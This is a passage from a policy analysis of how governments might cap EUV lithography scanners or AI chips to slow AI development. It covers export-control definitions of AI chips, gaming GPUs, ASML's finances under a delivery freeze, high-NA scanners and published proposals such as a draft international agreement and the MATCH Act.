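The first version of the US rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The RTX 4090 was fast enough but had no such link, so Nvidia could sell it in China. A year later, BIS (2023) replaced those criteria with simpler ones based on TPP and performance density. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so the new rule covered it, even though most buyers wanted it for games.

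Nvidia responded within weeks with the RTX 4090 D for China. It has 11% fewer processing cores than the ordinary RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,710, just under the limit. The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025, with a TPP of about 4,750. Nvidia kept all the cores of the ordinary RTX 5090 in that card and slowed only its AI calculations, by 29%.

The Chinese cards show that a maker can quickly adjust a product to fit a numerical limit. But they saved no EUV capacity, because each still needs a die of the same size. If a regulator used the finished card's TPP to decide which EUV passes count as AI production, Nvidia could exclude GB202 wafers from the count by slowing the cards down slightly.

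### The rules in late 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed where exporters need a licence more than which chips are covered. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send covered GPUs to about 45 countries, five of them new, including Singapore and Brazil. The same article still describes 3A090.a in terms of TPP and performance density. The thresholds and the treatment of gaming cards probably haven't changed, since neither Holland & Knight nor Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists them among the main changes.

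Fast gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 are covered by US export controls, but exporters can use two licence exceptions, NAC and ACA, that are not available for data-centre chips in 3A090.a. NAC requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS can then require a licence. ACA needs no notification and applies to less restricted countries, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* explains.

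The November rule also added a test for whole data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100s or 223 of its newer B300s would exceed this limit. By the same calculation, 1,790 RTX 5090s would too. Installing 10,000 RTX 5080s, with a combined TPP of 36 million, would not trigger this control because the RTX 5080 is not a covered chip under the rule.

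Foundries and packaging companies face a stricter rule, which presumes that any advanced logic chip they export is a data-centre AI chip until someone shows otherwise. The evidence can be a datasheet from an approved designer or a low transistor count. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, and the foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits in a square millimetre. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule narrowed these options for some designers.

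A fab could count a chip's transistors without knowing who will buy it, which would make this test convenient for tracking EUV use. But the count alone is too crude to separate AI chips from consumer chips. Apple reports 92 billion transistors for the M3 Max, a laptop processor, and Nvidia reports the same number, to the nearest billion, for its GB202 graphics chip.

### Four tests and their mistakes

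A regulator could define an AI chip by its computing speed, its memory, its links to other chips or its declared use. Each test makes mistakes in both directions:

| Test | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed: TPP of 4,800 or more | an RTX 5090 in a gaming PC | Nvidia's H20 accelerator |
| Memory: has HBM | AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card from 2019 | Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre GPU used for AI |
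| Links: 600 gigabytes a second or more | a server processor with many ordinary connections | Nvidia's H800 accelerator |
| Declared use: sold for data centres | an L4 used for streaming video | an RTX 4090 bought for gaming and installed in an AI server |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just too low for either category, and its density is only about 2.9. But it has 96 gigabytes of HBM and about 4,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than the standard H100. That makes it good for running language models.

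Adding a limit on memory bandwidth would catch the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses such a limit for faster chips. It offers case-by-case review, instead of a likely refusal, for some exports to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit counts graphics memory as well as HBM, so a chipmaker cannot avoid it by changing the type of memory.

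Any bandwidth limit low enough to cover the L40S, a data-centre card, would still cover the RTX 5090, a gaming card, because the L40S has 864 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, less than half as much as the RTX 5090. Checking for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separates current products better, because new gaming cards don't use it and inspectors can see the connections for it on the die. However, this test would miss the server version of the GB202.

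Links between chips matter because large models run on many chips at once. The RTX 5090 can exchange about 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the computer, counting both directions, while Nvidia's B200 accelerator can exchange 1,800 with other accelerators. The two chips differ much more in link speed than in memory bandwidth, so fast links are a good sign that a chip is meant for large AI systems. However, Nvidia got around the 2022 limit by reducing the H800's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

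The links test also catches some chips that are not accelerators. BIS defines a chip's link speed as the total for all its inputs and outputs. By that definition, an AMD server processor with 128 ordinary PCIe 5.0 connections reaches about 1,000 gigabytes a second, although a company may use it only to run payroll. The test therefore works only together with a minimum computing speed.

Declared use comes closest to what a regulator cares about, but it is the easiest to falsify. Nvidia's software licence already forbids most data-centre use of GeForce cards, yet people have built AI servers with them anyway. The November rule shows how an honest declaration might work. According to Holland & Knight, it exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the company files a report describing it.

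The best combination of methods for an EUV account would probably start with features of the die. A regulator could count a design as AI if it had a high TPP and either connections for HBM or fast links to other chips. This would exclude gaming GPUs, and would include the H20 if the TPP threshold were about 2,000. Server cards such as the RTX PRO 6000 would need a separate count based on sales. Independent laboratories could check the finished products, as the January 2026 rule already requires for exports to China. Under that rule, the laboratory picks a sample from each batch and measures computing speed, memory bandwidth and link speed.

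### PCs, desktop AI machines and the rest of the server

Phone and PC processors now include small AI units, but these are far below all the thresholds. Microsoft requires 40 trillion operations a second for its Copilot+ PCs. At 8 bits, this is a TPP of 320, a fifth of the lowest threshold. The law adds up all the processing units on a chip, so a strong graphics unit raises the total, but an ordinary laptop chip is still well below the lowest threshold.

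Desktop AI machines are harder to classify. Nvidia's DGX Spark, which is about the size of a thick book, has a TPP of about 2,000. Its 128 gigabytes of memory can hold a large model, but it runs the model slowly because its memory bandwidth is only 273 gigabytes a second. The larger DGX Station contains a GB300, from the same family as the B300. National Law Review put the B300's TPP at 54,000, eight times the RTX 5090's. A rule that exempted all desktop computers would also exempt the GB300 in the DGX Station.

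Server processors and network chips raise the opposite problem, because an AI cluster cannot work without them but most do little of the arithmetic that TPP measures. A network switch chip used only to connect accelerators might have a negligible TPP. Some server processors, however, now include AI units. Intel's can do 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each clock cycle, so by a rough calculation, a 128-core processor running at 2 gigahertz would have a TPP of about 4,200, which is more than an RTX 5080 has.

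A regulator could leave server processors and network chips out of the AI account without losing much control, because an AI company that cannot get more accelerators has little use for more network chips. But the EUV passes used to make those chips would count as non-AI use, so AI's share would look smaller than it is. If a chip design is used only in AI clusters, the regulator could add it to the AI account by name.

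Researchers who propose limits on AI computing generally draw the line at data-centre accelerators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips meant for AI, and recommends leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. It also recommends reviewing the list of controlled technology periodically. A fixed TPP limit would need such reviews, because a successor to the RTX 5080 that was a third faster would reach 4,800. The regulator would then have to raise the limit or start treating more gaming cards as AI chips.

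### What a room full of gaming cards can do

The case for ignoring gaming cards depends on how useful they are for AI in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis and leave open whether such chips could be used to break an AI agreement.

Consumer graphics cards can be very useful for running models. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one RTX 5090. The card can read those 16 gigabytes about 112 times a second, so it can generate up to about 110 tokens a second for one user. But DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs at least 11 of the cards at 4 bits, with data passing between them over slow connections, while two B200s could hold it.

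Training is harder on GeForce cards, partly because Nvidia halves their speed for the more precise additions that training normally uses. With those additions, an RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100. Its training speed is therefore about 21% of the H100's, even though its total processing performance (TPP) is 42% of the H100's.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 38 RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards match 16 H100s. They would cost about $76,000 at their launch price of $1,999 each,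 though shops have often charged much more.

The next table shows how long groups of RTX 5090s would take to reach the treaty's two thresholds. The times are based on the cards running at 30% of their peak training speed, which is optimistic for large groups with slow links.

| RTX 5090s | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 48 days | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 6 months |
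| 10,000 | 4 to 5 hours | 18 days |

A small group of consumer cards could therefore do training that the treaty would monitor, but training that it would ban requires a large group. The large group might be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand RTX 5090s draw just under 6 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling and other equipment.

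Whether so many gaming cards could work together efficiently is uncertain. In 2025, researchers at Pluralis, which develops methods for training over the internet, reported that they could compress the data passing between machines enough to train models with billions of parameters on low-end GPUs over home connections. Prime Intellect, another company in this field, released INTELLECT-2 the same year. The company made it by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model through trial and error, using practice answers generated on contributors' GPUs around the world. Generating answers suits scattered machines because it needs little communication between them. Neither project was close in scale to training a frontier model from scratch.

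Gaming cards are a concern for an agreement that tries to stop every mid-sized training run. They matter much less for a cap meant to slow the growth of AI computing as a whole, because companies building gigawatt-scale data centers would struggle with the cards' slow links and small memories.

### How many EUV passes are at stake

Gaming GPUs' share of EUV capacity has to be estimated from assumptions. Suppose makers sell 60 million discrete GPUs a year for desktops and laptops, with an average die of 250 square millimetres and 12 gigabytes of memory. A wafer yields about 210 usable dies of that size, so the GPUs need about 286,000 wafers a year. Nvidia makes its current gaming GPUs on a process in the N5 family. If that process takes 10 to 20 EUV passes per wafer, the dies need 2.9 to 5.7 million passes a year.

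The memory adds 0.4 to 2 million passes, depending on whether it has one EUV layer or five. The total is 3.3 to 7.7 million passes, or 2 to 5% of what the world's scanners could make in 2026 at Patel's rate. If the regulator counted every gaming GPU as an AI chip, AI's estimated share would rise from about 25% to 27–29%. Doubling the number of GPUs sold would double the increase.

Most arguments about where to draw the line between AI and consumer chips concern only the fastest graphics cards, which account for a small share of EUV use. If Nvidia sold 2 million RTX 5090s a year and got 55 usable dies from each wafer, making their processors would take 0.4 to 0.7 million EUV passes, at most half a percent of the total. Treating these cards as AI chips would annoy gamers but would not noticeably tighten a cap.

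The larger risk is that a company would use an exemption for gaming GPUs to make server cards. If Nvidia used all 286,000 wafers for GB202 dies, it could make nearly 16 million server cards. Together, these would on paper have as much computing speed as 2.3 million B300s. They would also need about twice as much graphics memory as the 60 million gaming cards. A regulator could guard against this by counting any die that ends up in a server card as an AI chip, and by investigating if passes for gaming designs rose much faster than sales to gamers.

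## What would a cap do to ASML and to new lithography?

A cap on EUV deliveries would cut ASML's sales however a regulator defines an AI chip. Holding deliveries at their 2025 level of 48 a year would cost ASML roughly €11 to €15 billion in 2028. It would probably still have enough money to develop new machines, which are needed for phones, PCs and ordinary memory as well as AI chips. Stopping deliveries completely would put that work at much greater risk, because ASML could not sell a new machine to anyone.

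### What ASML earns

ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. EUV scanners brought in about a third of that:

| Source of sales | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 17 EUV scanners | €4.1 billion |
| DUV and older types of scanner | €4.3 billion |
| Servicing and upgrades | €3.3 billion |

The split between EUV and DUV comes from Tom's Hardware, which also reports that logic makers bought 54% of the equipment by value and memory makers 46%.

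ASML expects 2026 sales of €44 to €45 billion, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. It forecasts a gross margin of about 56%, so about 56 cents of each euro of sales should be left after the cost of making and servicing the machines. That money pays for research, which cost €1.2 billion in the first quarter, according to ASML's *Q1 2026 financial results* (2026), and €1.3 billion in the second, according to its *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026). ASML forecast about €1.2 billion for each of the other two quarters, which would bring the year's total to about €4.9 billion, or 11% of sales. In the third quarter alone, ASML spent €4.1 billion on buying back its own shares, nearly as much as the year's research.

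### What a freeze would cost

ASML is considering capacity for about 110 standard EUV scanners in 2028, so a freeze at 48 would remove about 62. The lost sales depend on the price of a scanner, which Khaleej Times reports as $200 million, or about €180 million. The 17 scanners sold in the third quarter brought in an average of €241 million, though some may have been high-NA machines, which cost about $400 million.

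| Cap | Compared with | Fewer scanners in 2028 | Lost sales at €180 million each | Lost sales at €241 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 48 | ASML's plan for 2028 | 62 | €11 billion | €15 billion |
| Freeze at 48 | deliveries in 2026 | 17 | €3 billion | €4 billion |
| Complete stop | ASML's plan for 2028 | 110 | €20 billion | €27 billion |
| Complete stop | deliveries in 2026 | 65 | €12 billion | €16 billion |

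DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) counts 44 standard scanners in 2025, so the other four of that year's 48 were apparently high-NA machines. A cap that held standard scanners at 44 would cost ASML up to €1 billion more.

Most of what ASML would lose under a freeze is future growth. The loss would equal a quarter to a third of what ASML expects to earn in 2026 if measured against its plan, but only 7 to 9% of sales if measured against its actual 2026 deliveries.

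ASML could pay for its current research under either a freeze or a complete stop, at least on paper. If its other sales stayed at their 2026 level, its total sales under a freeze would be about €40 billion. At a 56% margin, about €16 billion would remain after research and administration. Under a complete stop, nearly €10 billion would remain. The margin would probably fall, because ASML would have to spread the cost of its factories over fewer machines, but even at 40% it would have about €5 billion left after a complete stop.

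These sums leave out what ASML is spending to expand. Jacobs, in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, puts its 2026 investment in property, equipment and infrastructure at about $2.2 billion. Under a freeze, some of the new space would stand empty. ASML now also asks customers for large down payments, and if a government cancelled the deliveries, someone would have to decide who kept that money.

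### How ASML could make up lost sales

ASML could charge more for each scanner. It already plans to raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026). Hsiao reports in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026) that TSMC, ASML's largest customer, resisted the increases.

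To earn as much revenue from 48 scanners as from 110, ASML would have to raise the price by 129%. It would need a smaller increase to earn the same gross profit, because it would save the cost of building the other 62. If EUV scanners have the same 56% margin as the company as a whole, a 72% increase would be enough. A 20% increase would keep gross profit from EUV at its 2026 level.

Chipmakers could afford a 72% increase in scanner prices if EUV passes became as valuable as in the earlier example, in which AI companies pay up to $2,500 extra for each. Each scanner could then earn nearly $1.5 billion more a year. The increase would add about $195 million to the price of a €241 million scanner, and the chipmaker would recover that in seven weeks. Spread over five years of passes, it would add less than $4 to the cost of a flagship phone, so phone buyers would lose much more from the shortage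 of passes than from ASML's higher prices.

But ASML might not be able to raise prices this far. It has only a handful of EUV customers, and it needs their cooperation to develop new machines. A government that imposed a cap might also limit prices, to stop a monopoly from profiting from the shortage.

Revenue from servicing and upgrades is already growing faster than sales of new machines. Infobae's *ASML gana un 57% más hasta septiembre* (2026) reports that it rose 40.9% to €8.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while machine sales rose 25.6% to €21.2 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, servicing and upgrades will bring in about €11.8 billion for the year. Raising that by a fifth would add €2.4 billion, or 16 to 21% of what the freeze would cost in 2028. Over time, though, ASML would have fewer new scanners to service.

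ASML could also sell more DUV scanners to chipmakers that turned to multi-patterning. A 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Nikon and Canon also make DUV scanners, but ASML would probably get most of the orders. The same article estimates ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 83%, while a JPMorgan estimate in KSL's *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* puts it at 94%.

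DUV sales could replace only part of the loss. In the third quarter, ASML sold 104 non-EUV scanners, eight of them used, for an average of about €41 million. At that price, it would have to sell 270 to 360 more a year to make up €11 to €15 billion. Immersion scanners cost more than the average, so ASML would need to sell fewer of them. But it expects to be able to make only about 220 in 2028, and chipmakers would want many of those even without a cap.

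### More passes from the same number of scanners

The upgrades that a delivery cap would encourage add a good deal of capacity. ASML's NXE:3800E can process 195 wafers an hour when new and 230 after an upgrade, according to Tom's Hardware. Upgrading 100 of them would add as much capacity as 18 new ones, but a regulator who counted only scanners would miss the increase.

New models offer larger gains. The next table shows how many upgraded NXE:3800Es it would take to match the output of 48 machines of each model. The speeds are ASML's ratings and targets.

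| Model | Expected or released | Wafers an hour | Capacity of 48 machines, in upgraded NXE:3800Es |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E, as first sold | 2024 | 195 | 41 |
| NXE:3800E, upgraded | available | 230 | 48 |
| NXE:3800F | 2027 | 260 | 54 |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–2031 | 300 | 63 |
| NXE:4200H | 2032–2033 | 330 | 69 |
| NXE:4600 | from about 2031 | 400 | 83 |

By the early 2030s, then, chipmakers limited to 48 new scanners a year could still be gaining nearly as much capacity each year as from the 85 that ASML plans to ship in 2027. Jacobs reports that ASML is also working on stronger light sources, which expose each wafer faster, though it will take years to install them widely.

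Over the first few years, upgrades would offset only part of the freeze. In the earlier model, the freeze leaves 37 fewer scanners working in 2028. To replace their output, chipmakers would have to upgrade more than 200 machines from 195 to 230 wafers an hour. That is more than all the EUV scanners ASML will have shipped from 2024 to 2026. Chipmakers would have bought many of these upgrades even without a cap, so only the additional ones would make up for missing scanners.

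If a regulator capped wafer capacity instead of machines, an allowance equal to the capacity of 48 upgraded NXE:3800Es would cover only 42 NXE:3800Fs. ASML would have to report every upgrade, and the regulator would have to set the dose of light for the speed test. The rule would also reduce ASML's income from upgrades, one of its main ways to make up for lost deliveries.

Faster scanners would make more chips available to both phone buyers and AI companies, so the more ASML got around the cap, the less the cap would limit AI.

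### Who pays for new lithography

ASML now pays for most of its research from its own sales, but it needed help to finish EUV. In 2012, when its annual sales were under €5 billion, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion over five years to its research on EUV and on machines for larger, 450-millimetre wafers. They also bought 23% of the company for about €3.85 billion. EUV eventually worked, but the move to larger wafers failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*.

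ASML now depends far less on such help. At its 2026 rate of spending, the customers' five-year research contribution would last less than four months. If a cap left ASML short of money, chipmakers might contribute again, since a faster scanner is worth more to a company that can buy only a few. But they would have less reason to pay for machines that the cap might stop them from using.

ASML's sales also pay for research at its suppliers. Zeiss, the German optics company, makes the mirrors for EUV scanners. In 2016 ASML agreed to buy 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-equipment business for €1 billion and to help pay for its work on high-NA optics.

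Suppliers might suffer more than ASML under a freeze. In October 2026 Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not what limited production. A supplier that had expanded to make parts for 110 scanners a year would lose more than half of those orders under a freeze at 48. ASML could make up some of its loss by selling software upgrades, but a company that makes mirrors or metal frames could not. ASML might have to spend some of its profit on keeping important suppliers in business, because, as Jacobs notes, a single missing component can hold up a whole machine.

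### High-NA scanners and larger masks

The most expensive new lithography at stake is high-NA EUV. These machines print features about 40% smaller than standard EUV scanners do, so chipmakers can print some layers in one exposure instead of several. Chipmakers have recently committed themselves to using them:

| Chipmaker | Use in production |
|---|---|
| Intel | some layers of some laptop processors, already on sale |
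| Samsung | DRAM by 2028 |
| SK hynix | from 2028 |
| TSMC | from 2030 |
| Micron | has ordered machines but given no date |

The first high-NA products are therefore laptop processors and memory, not AI accelerators, so a delay to high-NA would affect ordinary computers as well as AI. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel's yields match those from standard EUV scanners.

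Large chips are a problem for high-NA machines. The optics shrink the mask's pattern eight times in one direction and four times in the other, so a standard six-inch-square mask covers a field of 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the usual size. A die larger than 429 square millimetres needs two exposures that meet exactly in the middle, a process called stitching. Tom's Hardware reports that stitching slows ASML's newest high-NA scanner from 175 wafers an hour to about 125.

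ASML and TSMC agreed in September 2026 to develop 6-by-12-inch masks, which would cover the full field at once. ASML (2026) aims to have a pilot line by 2031 and scanners ready for production by 2033. Samsung has joined the effort, and Intel has supported the idea for more than three years. ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, expects the masks to raise the machines' productivity by 40%, according to Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help*.

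Going from 125 to 175 wafers an hour is also a 40% increase, so Pieters's figure may apply mainly to chips that need stitching. Large AI accelerator dies need it, but a phone processor of about 100 square millimetres fits in half a field. Phone buyers might therefore gain less from the larger masks than AI companies, although ASML expects the masks to lower chipmaking costs more generally.

If a cap counted each high-NA machine as one scanner, ASML could earn about twice as much from each permitted delivery by selling high-NA machines. Exempting these machines would give ASML's research more protection, but it would also give AI chips more protection from the cap. TSMC expects to use high-NA for more and more layers, mainly because of the transistors that AI chips will need.

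Even a use cap could fail to limit some of the gain from high-NA machines. Suppose a fine layer takes two passes on a standard scanner but one on a high-NA machine. If the cap counted all passes equally, a chipmaker could print that layer on twice as many wafers by switching to high-NA.

A strict cap could also discourage the companies that would make the new masks. They need new equipment to make, inspect and carry the masks, and will recover the cost only if chipmakers buy enough high-NA scanners. According to KSL, some experts already doubted that chipmakers would use high-NA widely enough to repay its development costs. The September commitments eased that doubt, but a cap that included high-NA machines would bring it back.

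### Whether research would slow down

The case for expecting slower progress is that ASML has less reason to develop a machine if it can sell fewer of them. How much less depends on the size of the cap. Suppose a new scanner costs €5 billion to develop, an invented figure, and stays on sale for six years:

| Scanners sold each year | Development cost per scanner |
|---|---|
| 110 | €8 million |
| 48 | €17 million |
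| 10 | €83 million |

A freeze at 48 scanners a year would add about €10 million to the cost of each one, or 4% of a €241 million price. ASML could probably pass that on to its customers. At ten scanners a year, the development cost per scanner would be more than a third of the price, and ASML might cancel the project or ask customers and governments to pay for it.

ASML's recent history also suggests that it could keep its research going under a moderate cap. In 2025 it delivered 48 EUV scanners while developing several new models. Demand has since grown so much that some customers are asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, so ASML would have little trouble selling every scanner a freeze allowed.

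The ban on selling EUV scanners to China provides some evidence. ASML has grown quickly without those sales and has coped with a fall in China's share of its business. That share was 42% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Investor.bg's *Поръчките на ASML надминаха очакванията, докато AI надпреварата подкрепя търсенето* (2025), and 23% a year later. In its October 2025 results, ASML (2025) said only that 2026 sales would not fall below those of 2025. It now expects them to be 35 to 38% higher.

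However, a worldwide cap would restrict ASML more than the ban on selling EUV scanners to China has. ASML could sell those scanners in other countries, but it could not sell scanners above a worldwide cap to anyone. Chinese companies also kept buying DUV machines and took an estimated 70% of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, partly to stockpile them before export rules tightened. And the AI boom raised demand in other countries just as China's share was falling. ASML's growth therefore shows that it can do without one country's EUV orders, but is little evidence of how it would respond to a lasting limit on its total output.

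A cap might change what ASML researches before it changes how much research ASML does. A cap on deliveries would make faster scanners more valuable, so ASML might move engineers from work on printing finer features to work on processing more wafers. Faster scanners make chips more plentiful, while finer features can make chips faster or reduce the power they use. Phone owners would benefit from both, as would doctors and scientists who need more computing power for medical images or simulations.

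Any slowdown in new lithography would take years to affect chips that are not for AI. Chipmakers have already started to use high-NA machines, and the NXE:3800F is due in 2027. If a cap led ASML to cut research that year, it would probably delay machines planned for the 2030s and affect phones and PCs later still.

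## Is it better to cap machines or products?

Governments that want to slow AI without reducing the supply of other chips would do better to cap AI products than EUV scanners. A cap on scanners is much easier to check, because one company makes them and ships only a few dozen a year, but about three quarters of what the scanners print is not for AI. A cap on products such as HBM or finished accelerators can avoid restricting other chips, though it needs definitions, records and inspectors.

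Governments could also monitor who has the scanners and what the machines print, without capping the number of machines or their output. Most published proposals call for monitoring EUV scanners or restricting who can buy them, but do not set a yearly limit.

### What the proposals ask for

The idea that ASML could be the key to regulating AI goes back to at least 2022, when Yglesias suggested it in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*.

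The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025. It would let companies keep making AI chips, provided inspectors could track every chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The researchers suggest monitoring the production of chips and HBM, as well as important inputs such as EUV scanners.

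The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Member countries could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling the equipment to make them would need the consent of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The researchers propose the stricter rule because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that bought the equipment and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer. By Patel's figures, about 3.4 scanners can print a gigawatt's worth of AI chips every year. If they lasted ten years, they could print ten gigawatts' worth, although the country would also need the rest of a fab and spare parts from ASML.

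This rule could work as a cap on EUV deliveries. The draft's definition of AI chipmaking equipment includes lithography machines that print AI chips, and TSMC can use its EUV scanners to print both AI chips and phone chips. The United States or China could therefore block TSMC from buying a scanner that it wanted for phone chips. The draft leaves equipment for other chips unrestricted between members, so the rule's effect would depend largely on how the council classified a machine that can print both.

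The draft also allows an explicit cap on products rather than machines. The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. If monitoring proves impossible, the researchers' fallback is a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs had closed or were making only non-AI chips.

The MIRI draft's commentary predicts that monitoring chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects", because phone chips are easy to tell from AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, makes a similar prediction. Both predictions are plausible for monitoring, but neither applies to a cap on the scanners that print both kinds of chip. The draft would also restrict research into making AI-relevant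 chips. ASML's next scanners and TSMC's next processes will serve phones too, so a strict reading of that restriction could delay better phone chips.

In July 2025 three of the same researchers had outlined a worldwide pause in making new AI chips, called a "Chip Production Moratorium". Barnett and colleagues argue that rival countries could easily verify it, because they would only have to check that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. They rate the technology for verifying that a fab has shut down as "high" in readiness, but inspections of a working fab as only "medium". Closing the most advanced fabs would also stop production of recent phone processors, and keeping those fabs open to make phone chips would require the harder inspections.

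Koopmanschap and Barten also think governments could halt AI chip production as a last resort, because so few fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers are involved. Only two of the eight proposals they compare, one of them the MIRI draft, include caps on chip production, and those two also include export controls on fab equipment.

Later proposals focus on who may buy the machines. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspections. He wants to keep the supply chain concentrated so that governments could restrain AI later. He thinks tracking new chips as they leave a few fabs is considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

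Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, writing in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, proposed that ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, shares their concerns but argues that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. Chipmakers want more scanners than ASML can build, so any machines it refused to sell to one buyer would probably go to another, and the rule would not reduce the total number of scanners in the world.

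The strictest proposals come from online forums. *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls for a halt to new accelerators for training data centres, enforced through EUV export controls and agreements with fabs. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* targets the fabs and EUV machines themselves, so it would also prevent the manufacture of recent phone processors.

### The machine rule closest to becoming law

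The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict chipmaking machines in one country, China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. It would tighten the rules on advanced DUV machines and end the servicing of machines already in China. Scanners need maintenance and spare parts, so ending servicing can limit the use of machines that have already been delivered. Critics warn that Chinese companies might respond by taking their scanners apart and copying them.

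Analysts expect the bill to affect far more than AI. In Business Day's *ASML shares slide as US Congress mulls further China export restrictions* (2026), Sandeep Deshpande of JPMorgan says that the shortage of chips in several markets "would get much worse". *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that losing ASML's machines or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, China's main makers of DRAM and flash memory. That would add to the pressure on prices for consumer devices and servers.

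These are forecasts, and the bill is not yet law. On 30 November, EU trade ministers were still urging Washington to drop it, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Deshpande also expected ASML to sell considerably more machines outside China as other chipmakers expanded to fill the gap, but a worldwide cap would rule out those extra sales.

### Six points of control

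A government could set a limit at any of six points between ASML's factory and a working AI system. The delay is how long the limit takes to reduce the supply of AI computing.

| Point of control | Firms or sites | AI's share of output | Delay | Other uses it would catch | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV deliveries | one seller, five main users | a quarter to just over half of new capacity | a year or more | phones, PCs, ordinary memory | old scanners switched to AI; upgrades; DUV |
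| EUV passes | five companies, over 300 scanners | about a quarter | about 4 months | phones, PCs, ordinary memory | chips printed with DUV, including Micron's HBM4 |
| HBM | three main makers | nearly all | about 2 months, or longer if buyers have stocks | some scientific computing | AI chips with other memory; ordinary DRAM in AI servers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC has about 90% | over 90% of CoWoS in 2025 | about 2 months | some network and server chips | other packaging methods; AI chips that need none |
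| Finished AI chips | one company has 86% | all, by definition | almost none | fast gaming cards, if the definition is broad | chips already sold; smuggled chips; chips just under the limit |
| Data centres | no complete list | nearly all, if the rule covers only AI chips | almost none at known sites | scientific and military computing | small or hidden sites |

The market shares for packaging and finished chips come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain. The delays for passes, HBM and packaging are based on Epoch AI's production lags of about 16 weeks for logic dies and 8 weeks for packaging.

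Compliance gets harder to check further down the table. An inspector of EUV deliveries would have had about 65 machines to follow in 2026. By the earlier figures, 20 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems would contain about 7 million accelerators and 56 million HBM stacks. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview republished by AIChief as *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us* that the company knows where all its shipped tools are. The claim is believable for a few hundred machines that need regular servicing, though he has an interest in making it.

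Data centres are much harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites. It could link 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. New sites can also appear quickly. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months.

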